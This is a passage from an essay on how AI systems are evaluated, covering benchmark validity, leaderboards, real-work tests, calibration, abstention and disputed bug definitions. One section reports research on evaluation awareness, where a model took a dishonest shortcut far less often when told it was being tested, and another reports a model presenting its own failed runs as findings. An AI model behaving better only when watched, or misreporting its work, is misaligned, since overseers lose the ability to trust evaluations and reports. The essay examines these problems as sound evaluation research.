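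Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the others could add error bars in an afternoon, but error bars assume that the questions were sampled roughly at random, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. For many benchmarks, even correctly calculated error bars would apply to a wider pool of questions that nobody has described.

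The review ends with a checklist in eight parts. Applied to GSM8K, it gives a fairly favourable result:

1. *Define the phenomenon.* GSM8K's creators did this, but they said the difficulty came from both reading and logic. Bean and colleagues would assess the two separately.
2. *Measure only that phenomenon.* Slips in arithmetic can hide good reasoning. The creators gave their own model a calculator, which Bean and colleagues would have built into the test for every model.
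3. *Build a representative set of tasks.* The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results. Reworded versions of the questions would make it stronger.
4. *Acknowledge the limits of reused data.* The creators wrote everything afresh.
5. *Prepare for contamination.* They kept no secret reserve of questions. Models later did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had seen the originals.
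6. *Use statistics to compare models.* The creators ran the models several times and reported how much the scores varied.
7. *Analyse the errors.* They did not do this.
8. *Justify construct validity.* They explained how GSM8K improved on earlier mathematics datasets, but said too little about how word problems relate to reasoning in general.

Bean and colleagues also suggest saying what a contested phenomenon is not, for instance that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning. This suits a humble technical practice because it takes one sentence and rules out a particular misreading. The checklist also includes items on excluded aspects and on a link to real applications, which leaves room for stating limits of the frame. It has no item on who else knows about the phenomenon, so the creators of a tutoring benchmark could complete it without speaking to a teacher.

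The review covers only conference papers, which leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Outside audits can cover some of these. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The reviewers verified one benchmark and judged three flawed. They had too little information to judge another four, so some evaluators evidently don't publish enough for outsiders to identify their benchmarks' limits.

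### Combining many imperfect tests

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to quantify construct validity in an Oxford master's thesis that reached a wider readership in February 2026. He starts from the premise that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on any one benchmark. If many flawed benchmarks are all meant to measure mathematical ability, combining them should give a better estimate than relying on one.

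Psychologists have a standard tool, the latent factor model, that explains a pattern of test scores by a small number of hidden abilities. It works less well for language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the main "ability" it finds is little more than a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have methods that predict scores from size, but these ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error in the scores. It fit results from a public leaderboard better than latent factor models did, on measures that penalize needless complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than the size-based approach did.

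This is progress on limits within the frame because it lets an evaluator estimate how much of a score reflects an ability that other tests also measure. But combining tests cancels only the errors that differ between them. If every mathematics benchmark uses tidy questions with a single right answer, the method will estimate ability at tidy questions, however many benchmarks it includes. Harding's warning about assumptions that a whole group shares also applies to tests.

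### Rankings that researchers distrust and still use

Stating an evaluation's limits matters even when readers distrust the scores, because they may use them anyway. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score or users' votes. According to the paper, all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough guides. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess that narrows the options.

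That summary probably makes the pattern look neater than it is. Five of the eight people had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the researchers counted six who showed this practical kind of scepticism. With a sample this small, the details are more useful than the counts.

Seven participants chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew, and one estimated that 90% of choices were made this way. Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. In private, then, these researchers ranked first-hand experience above numbers, reversing the hierarchy that Widder describes. But this was the experience of fellow computer scientists, whose views are already taken seriously. The three who worked on natural language processing also said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-scoring models, so numbers still carried authority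 in reviews that affected their careers.

Participants mostly wanted information that would help them choose a model. Seven asked for the cost of using each model, and five asked for separate scores by type of task. Four wanted to know who casts the votes in rankings based on human preference. Some also asked for confidence intervals. One participant from outside natural language processing did not know what a score of 68% or 72% on a well-known benchmark meant, and an error bar alone would not have helped. These readers would have learned nothing new from a general warning that benchmarks are imperfect.

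### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. A buyer who looked only at the index might have thought the two models were interchangeable.

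Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on those tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Epoch AI thus published evidence that its own best-known number leaves out something an employer would care about.

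Any single index hides differences like this. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra, the previous OpenAI model, led the overall index by two points, it trailed Fable 5.1 by three on software engineering. Separating the benchmarks by subject revealed that gap, but finding the gap at work took people who knew the job and could say what was wrong with a piece of work.

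In *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an earlier round of the same tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that a grade of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a response length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A grader who only checked whether the report contained findings might have missed the mistake.

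The team dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the average describes work that AI still fails at, not all of Epoch's work. The October round also had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess for illustration), a 17-point average gap would have an interval of about plus or minus 17 points. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an earlier trial with just three tasks, openly defends giving up some rigour for more realism. It compares ordinary benchmarking to searching under a streetlight because the light is good there, and says that the three tasks do not represent its author's whole job.

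"Real work" also needs a definition. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although it did badly at software engineering. This doesn't contradict Epoch's result, because a research group and a chip designer need different things, but neither test can support a claim as broad as one model being "better at real work".

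### Tests that run out and tests that models recognize

An evaluator may also discover that a test is too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported that it could not find one with these tasks and would need more hard ones. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next overview, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

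Harder tasks would ease that problem, so it lies within the frame. METR has also stated limits that come from its own position. In the opening lines of its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) explains that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. It adds that the observations date from September and refers readers to a later METR assessment that drew on much more internal information.

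In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said this made the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The disclosure weakens Anthropic's own evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic had taken a similar step in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version raised the company's rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

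Evaluators who report a limit should also say how it affects their results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic measured how often a model's suspicion that it was being tested mattered. Investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the audit makes them look safer than they are, but readers can't tell by how much.

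In a small experiment, peralice (2026) estimated such an effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes a task that offered Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one obviously artificial task. The added line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, so noticing a test may not explain the whole drop.

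Such experiments let evaluators study part of the problem, but they can't remove it. A model may already have detected signs of a test before anyone adds the line, and every new test is another chance for it to detect them. Evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use, including reports from people who saw a model do something it never did in testing.

Readers may also need to know which result would have changed the evaluator's mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes Anthropic's tests for biological risk on this point. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's next risk threshold, but he wants to know what score would have counted as crossing it. Without that score, an evaluator can carefully report every result and uncertainty and still decide by impression.

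### Rigour and the number of caveats

In *Rigor in AI* (2025), Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues argue that AI researchers usually understand rigour as the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods, and that this narrow view has contributed to inflated claims about what AI can do. They want a broader view of methodological rigour and add five other kinds. Epistemic rigour concerns the background knowledge that informs the choice of what to work on. Normative rigour concerns how the norms and beliefs of a discipline, community or person influence the work. Conceptual rigour means clearly defining what one is studying. Reporting rigour concerns what researchers disclose and how. Interpretative rigour concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

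In the comparison of models A and B, calculating the confidence interval is a matter of methodological rigour. An evaluator could do this correctly and still fall short on the other five kinds of rigour, for example by calling the test a measure of intelligence. Epistemic and normative rigour come closest to Widder's proposal, since they require researchers to examine the assumptions they made before collecting any data. The word "rigour" may also help, because engineers already admire it and may accept as part of good research work they would skip if it were called ethics. Widder has reason to be wary of that advantage because it depends on making ethics sound like engineering.

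The more practical objection to such demands is that every evaluation has more limits than anyone could list. A school that has to choose a tutor by Friday can't use a result with forty qualifications. Long lists also hide the serious limits among trivial ones, and they let evaluators claim afterwards that they gave a warning. A reader who gives up on the list may rely on the score alone.

This objection is right about length but gives no reason to leave out the limits that matter. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, and suggest putting the completed version in an appendix with an explanation for each item skipped. The summary then needs only a claim of the right size and the limits that could change the reader's decision. For the school, and supposing that the evaluator had also spoken to some teachers, it might read:

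> Model B answered 332 of 400 mathematics word problems correctly, and model A answered 320. On problems like these, B is probably better by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. We did not test how well either model helps a pupil who is stuck. Six teachers tried both with their classes, and four of them preferred A because it asked pupils to explain their thinking. Their comments are in the appendix.

This summary takes about 70 words, and a school could reasonably choose A after reading it. The evaluator has left out the exact prompts and the date of the tests, which a researcher would need to repeat the study but the school would not. To choose the caveats for the summary, the evaluator has to know what the readers will use it to decide. An evaluator who has never worked in a school would do well to ask the teachers about that too.

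## Systems that report their own uncertainty or decline to answer

An evaluation measures how often a system is right across many questions, but a user wants to know how far to rely on one answer. A pupil who knows that a tutoring program solves 83% of word problems still can't tell whether the solution on the screen is correct. Developers have four main ways to signal the reliability of individual answers while the system is in use.

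| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A question and the model's answer | A probability that the answer is right | The model may be overconfident |
| Conformal prediction | A question, plus past cases with known answers | A set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate | New cases may not resemble the past ones |
| Verbal hedge | A question and the model's answer | Words such as "I'm not sure, but" | Readers may doubt right and wrong answers alike |
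| Abstention | A question, a confidence estimate and a threshold | An answer or a refusal | The model may ignore the threshold, and a refusal may do harm |

### Confidence scores and calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

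A calibrated score can still be useless. At the invented clinic from the discussion of research papers, patients missed 18% of appointments. A model that gave every patient an 18% chance of missing an appointment would be perfectly calibrated on the clinic's records, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which patients to ring.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

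ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest models in the test. A human volunteer scored 0.105. This was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison shows little about people in general.

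A quarter of the questions had answers a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models gave a sensible confidence of about 25% on these but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some colours are more likely than others. They were underconfident, which usually does less harm than overconfidence.

Developers can get a confidence score by calculating it from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, asking the model for a number, or repeating the question and seeing how often the answers agree. None of these methods measures correctness directly. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. The title of a 2026 paper describes a similar problem with the numbers models state: *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

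Training can also make calibration worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until later training by reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI charts reproduced by Kalai and colleagues. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same tendency in four families of small open models. When developers trained these models towards preferred answers, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points but accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that users prefer answers that sound certain, according to earlier research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

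### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose an app identifies wild plants from photographs, and its developer wants the set to include the right species at least 90% of the time. The developer takes 99 photographs that the model has never seen and whose species a botanist has confirmed. The developer records the probability the model gives to the correct species for each photograph, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.15, the app will list every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

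The guarantee holds because a user's photograph, if it is like the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the correct species has a high enough probability to make the list. A clear photograph might produce only "cow parsley", while a blurred one might produce "cow parsley or hemlock", which is a useful warning because hemlock is poisonous.

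The 90% is an average over all photographs. If a tenth of them show rare plants, the app could include the right species for 95% of the common plants but only 45% of the rare ones and still meet its target. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the botanist's photographs show plants in flower and a user sends a seedling in March, the counting argument no longer applies, and the app will not indicate this.

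A chatbot can word its answers in so many ways that listing the possible ones is rarely practical, so researchers have adapted the method to help a model decide when to decline to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) compares one such method with seven other confidence signals on six sets of questions. It measures how well each signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new method scored between 0.68 and 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

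Moon's experiments show how a related method can fail when the questions change. Moon asked models whether their own answers were right, used questions with known answers to convert the replies into probabilities, and released only answers with a probability above 75%. When the questions used for the conversion came from the same pool as the test questions, the method did slightly better than never answering. When Moon based the conversion on general trivia and tested it on a collection that deliberately included obscure subjects, the method did worse than never answering. When Moon swapped the two sets of questions, it was merely too cautious.

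### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models present guesses as facts partly because most tests reward guessing. When a test is scored on accuracy alone, a right answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

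They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and charging for mistakes. A right answer earns 1, abstention (declining to answer) earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, and at 75% it is zero.

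A successor paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives figures for two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show the results of applying the scoring rule to those figures.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
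| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The higher rank wouldn't reflect greater knowledge, since GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the researchers told both models never to abstain.

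The same paper tests a simple remedy on four stronger models. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated the rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

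### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon shows that a high rate of abstention is weak evidence that a model is applying the rule, because the wording of the request can raise the rate by itself. In tests of 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but it fell by 0.8 points.

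Some models had little room to abstain more, but the threshold made hardly any difference even in models that abstained on only about half the questions. Moon also trained one model to respect thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered over 90%. An organization that relies on abstention for safety would want to test it with the prompts its staff write.

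A model's confidence can still affect what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence was about ten times stronger a predictor of whether it would abstain than question difficulty or other features. In related work that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set the confidence threshold at only 10%, so it seems to have had a threshold of its own.

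For the newest models, the best measurements come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and deducts none for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched in November 2025. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

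Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and it gave partial answers or refused on the remaining 9%. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, but a small model called LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it declines to answer nearly all the others.

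The net score can also improve while the hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Someone choosing a model to look up drug doses would want both numbers.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

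Even a well-calibrated signal helps only if people use it well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Users need to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, though designers often say their goal is to increase or reduce trust. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and a general warning leads a user to reject ten at random. On average, eight of the rejected answers will be right.

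Several older experiments found roughly this pattern. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when it displayed high confidence, as the designers intended, but made no better decisions overall. Cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people, so they had nothing better to replace a doubtful recommendation with. In another experiment, hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but no more accurate.

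The wording of a hedge matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Their own experiment tested whether more detailed signals work better. They divided 192 people into four groups and gave everyone the same eight difficult medical questions, with answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in red. Everyone could search the web or open the links provided.

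People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

With about 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. Villavicencio and colleagues also deliberately kept the signals as current methods produce them, including high confidence in some wrong answers, so the displays sometimes misled readers. Each display also estimated uncertainty differently, so the experiment can't show whether the amount of detail made the difference. It does show that giving people more information about uncertainty can make them less careful.

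Researchers also need to watch what people do over time. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings for people who ask chatbots about their health. Participants read scripted conversations, saw the warning once, and rated how certain they felt about when to rely on a chatbot. According to the paper, someone can feel certain about this and be wrong, and the results may not apply to people with less digital or health literacy, who may need such warnings most.

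### Humble AI and humble users

Some developers call these techniques humility. In 2020 the software company DataRobot introduced "Humble AI". DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020) describes this feature as a way to protect predictions when a model may be less confident. Users write rules for identifying uncertain predictions. The system can then replace such a prediction with a "safe" one, override an extreme value, or make no prediction.

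Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Humble AI*, use the same name for the aim of bringing the use of AI to make predictions about people into better alignment with "our moral aims". Such predictions include whether someone will repay a loan or appear at a bail hearing, and whether a child is safe. They influence who gets credit, who waits for trial at home, and who keeps custody of a child.

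Their examples show a weakness in scoring abstention as zero. If a chatbot declines to name a kiosk's colour, the person who asked is no worse off. But a court still has to decide what to do with a defendant, and if the software makes no prediction and the usual practice is detention, the defendant waits in jail. Refusing a loan may be the safe default for a lender, but it isn't safe for an applicant who needs the money to keep a business open. The designer therefore has to decide what happens after the system abstains and who bears the consequences.

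Abstention could serve Widder's purpose if it led to a conversation with the applicant. She may know that the missed payments on her record date from a month in hospital, and a loan officer who rings to ask will learn something the model could not represent. She has no chance to explain this if the case goes to a second model or to an official who reads the same file.

In *AI's Humility Problem*, Graeff (2026) worries about the humility of people who use AI. Graeff argues that generative AI lets people use knowledge that is beyond them "without helping us appreciate the boundaries of our understanding". A student who gets a fluent explanation of contract law may feel the knowledge is now hers, and have less reason to listen to someone who has practised law for years. Graeff sees humility as a civic virtue because democracy and collaboration depend on people being open to what others know.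 As part of the remedy, Graeff proposes that engineering courses make it normal to admit uncertainty, show that knowledge has social origins, and reward students for engaging with unfamiliar perspectives.

Graeff bases this argument on reading across several fields and on personal experience, including graduate study at the MIT Media Lab, whose culture of innovation is an example of how computing environments reward displays of speed and certainty. The argument concerns what may happen, and Graeff doesn't measure whether users have become less humble. The reduced checking in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment fits the worry, but two of the displays also made people less sure of their own answers, which fits it less well. Graeff also accepts that AI could help people see their limitations. A tutor that asks a pupil to explain a step before confirming it might do this better than one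 that reports being 83% sure.

### A calibrated model with a bad label

A calibrated probability shows the user how often the system is wrong by the standard its developers chose, but not whether they chose the right standard or asked the right question.

The clinic's model shows how much these can differ. Suppose it gives 1,000 appointments a 30% chance of being missed, and the clinic later records 300 of them as missed. The model is perfectly calibrated on these cases. A receptionist then checks the records against the telephone log and finds that 120 of the 300 patients had rung to cancel and given up because nobody answered. Only 180 patients, or 18% of the 1,000 appointments, had stayed away without trying to tell the clinic.

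Checking the model against more records of the same kind would only confirm the 30%. If a second model put these patients' chance of staying away without trying to cancel at 18%, it would be closer to the truth, but its Brier score on the clinic's labels would be 0.224, worse than the first model's 0.210. An engineer who trusted the labels would call the second model underconfident and recalibrate it up to 30%.

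The other signals have the same weakness. A conformal set includes the recorded label at the guaranteed rate, whether or not that label is correct. Abstention may not help either, because the model may be most confident about the patients who always ring at the busiest time. The clinic can correct its labels and recalibrate the model once somebody finds the problem in the telephone log, but the model's confidence scores gave nobody a reason to look there. Even the corrected model would not prompt the clinic to ask whether it should spend its money on predicting absences or on answering the telephone.

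Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of training text contain many factual errors, which language models may reproduce. *Innovation* (2026) explains that earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only when it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes would not count. This is a reasonable simplification for proving theorems, but it is not enough for a user who wants to know what is true.

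A model can also misunderstand the question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The answer may be accurate and the model's confidence justified, but it doesn't help the person who asked. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error because nobody can judge them from the question and answer alone.

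Calibration still matters, because if the clinic's model were badly calibrated, staff would waste calls on patients who were going to come anyway. Uncertainty can also help people notice what the model's framing leaves out. If its predictions for Monday appointments stayed uncertain however much data it received, a curious engineer might ask the receptionists what was different about Mondays, since the uncertainty alone would not explain it.

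The people who deploy a system can state the other kind of limit themselves, next to the score. At the clinic, the screen could read:

> There is a 30% chance that we will record this appointment as missed. Our records include patients who tried to cancel and could not get through. Please ring the patient before giving the slot to someone else.

This message would be a humble technical practice in Widder's sense. The experiments on hedges and confidence displays don't show that busy staff would follow it, but the clinic could check by counting the calls.

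## Who decides what counts as a fault

When patients at the invented clinic try to cancel but can't get through, the software records their appointments as missed. A receptionist could report this to the supplier as a bug. The supplier might answer that its developers designed the program to record every unattended appointment as missed, so nothing is broken. The receptionist and the supplier agree about what the program does but disagree about whether it should.

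Widder and Le Goues (2024), in *What Is a 'Bug'?*, argue that such disagreements occur throughout software engineering. Somebody has to judge that a behavior is wrong and worth fixing, although engineers tend to talk about bugs as technical facts. Those whose judgement prevails are often clients with money or people with engineering knowledge.

### Why tests and specifications don't settle it

Researchers who build automatic repair tools treat a bug as a failing test, and call it fixed when the test passes. But tests also fail because they are flaky (they pass on one run and fail on the next) or because a line of code breaks a style rule. A program can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. The clinic's software, for example, would pass a test of whether unattended appointments appear as missed.

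A formal specification states what a program should do precisely enough for engineers to prove that the code matches it. *What is a "bug"?* (2024), the preprint of the same article, points out that software rarely comes with a full specification, so the developers' intention stays implicit or only partly documented. Even a complete specification would contain its writers' choices. If the clinic's supplier had specified that "unattended" means "missed", engineers could prove that the code matched the specification, and the software would still do what the receptionist complained about.

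Most modern definitions of a fault rely on the developers' intention, but users may see things differently. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives the example of a statistics program with an error message that is clear to its developer but confusing to a user, who reports it as a bug. Users also come to depend on mistakes. According to Hyrum's Law, a saying among programmers, once a system has enough users, somebody will rely on each thing it does, whether or not the developers intended it. Developers may then leave a mistake in place because fixing it would break someone's work.

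Projects nearly always receive more bug reports than they can handle, so maintainers sort them, a process called triage. They often close a report with a label such as INVALID or WONTFIX, meaning that they can't change the behavior or that they intended it. Widder and Le Goues accept that maintainers know their software well and may be the right people to decide. Their point is that expertise doesn't make the decision objective. The receptionist couldn't tell from WONTFIX whether the supplier thinks the records are right, finds the repair too expensive, or has never considered the patients. A supplier that wanted to apply Widder's idea of humble technical practice to triage could write a few sentences instead:

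> We are closing this report. The software records every unattended appointment as missed, as we designed it to. We considered adding an entry for patients who tried to cancel, but no clinic has offered to pay for it. We have not spoken to any patients. The local patients' forum has collected accounts of the problem.

The patients would be no better off at first, but the clinic's manager would know that money decided the matter, and could offer some.

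Widder and Le Goues's claim that "Bugs become meaningful only when people agree" is too strong for some bugs. An engineer in one study they cite was worried about a numerical error that could kill crane operators, and the cranes would be just as dangerous if the whole company agreed to ignore it. Engineers can find out what a program does by running it, but whether it should do that depends on what people want from it and whose interests count, so the claim holds for that question.

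### Robots on the kerb ramp

In Pittsburgh, food delivery robots waited on kerb ramps for the crossing signal to change. This stranded wheelchair users in traffic lanes, because they needed the ramps to get back onto the pavement. A cautious engineer would probably want a robot to wait at the kerb until the signal changes, and these robots would pass a test of whether they stay out of the road. Widder and Le Goues still call blocking the ramps "surely a bug", as serious a candidate for research datasets as a segmentation fault, a crash that happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access.

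Lived experience can reveal a fault that technical methods can then handle. A wheelchair user could describe in a sentence the problem with a robot stopping on a ramp, which more tests of the existing kind would not have exposed. Once someone had described it, engineers could write a new test that fails whenever a robot does this.

The crane example comes from a 2023 study by Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb of ethical concerns that 115 software engineers had met in their work. Other concerns in the study were harder to turn into technical problems. Some engineers objected to the business itself, for instance because it was a military contractor, and no test can settle an objection like that. In practice, the manager or client decided which ethical problems counted as bugs. Many of the engineers struggled to get support even for straightforward repairs. They were told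 that a fix would be "too much work" or that the client hadn't asked for it, much as the virtual reality developer was told that no customer had asked for a choice of skin colour.

GenderMag is a method for finding what its creators call gender inclusiveness bugs, design details that make software harder for some people, such as many women, to use. It draws on research showing that ways of solving problems tend to cluster by sex. Designers, who are typically men, work through their software as someone who uses it differently would. Widder and Le Goues like the term "bug" because it carries moral weight, so a team may fix a problem it would otherwise have considered outside its job.

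This fits poorly with Widder's own warning about ethics that earns respect by resembling engineering. Designers take a woman's difficulty with a program seriously because a recognized method has classified it as a bug, and they may never have met her. But a bug report has a number, an owner and usually a deadline, while a team can listen politely to a complaint and then forget it. The word "bug" seems worth borrowing as long as people can file bug reports in their own terms, without first showing that a method predicted their trouble.

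Research datasets reflect the maintainers' judgements, because they mostly contain bugs from open source projects that maintainers understood well and thought important enough to fix. If maintainers gave a bug low priority because it affected few people, and those people were disproportionately disabled, researchers may never see it. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents find and fix bugs without a report to guide them, continues this practice. Its reviewers sorted bugs that had already been accepted into three categories: wrong output, crashes and similar failures, and faulty handling of invalid input. These categories are sensible for comparing agents, but a robot that stops on a ramp exactly as designed fits none of them well. A high score would show that an agent finds the kind of bug that maintainers already recognize.

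### Showing the choices

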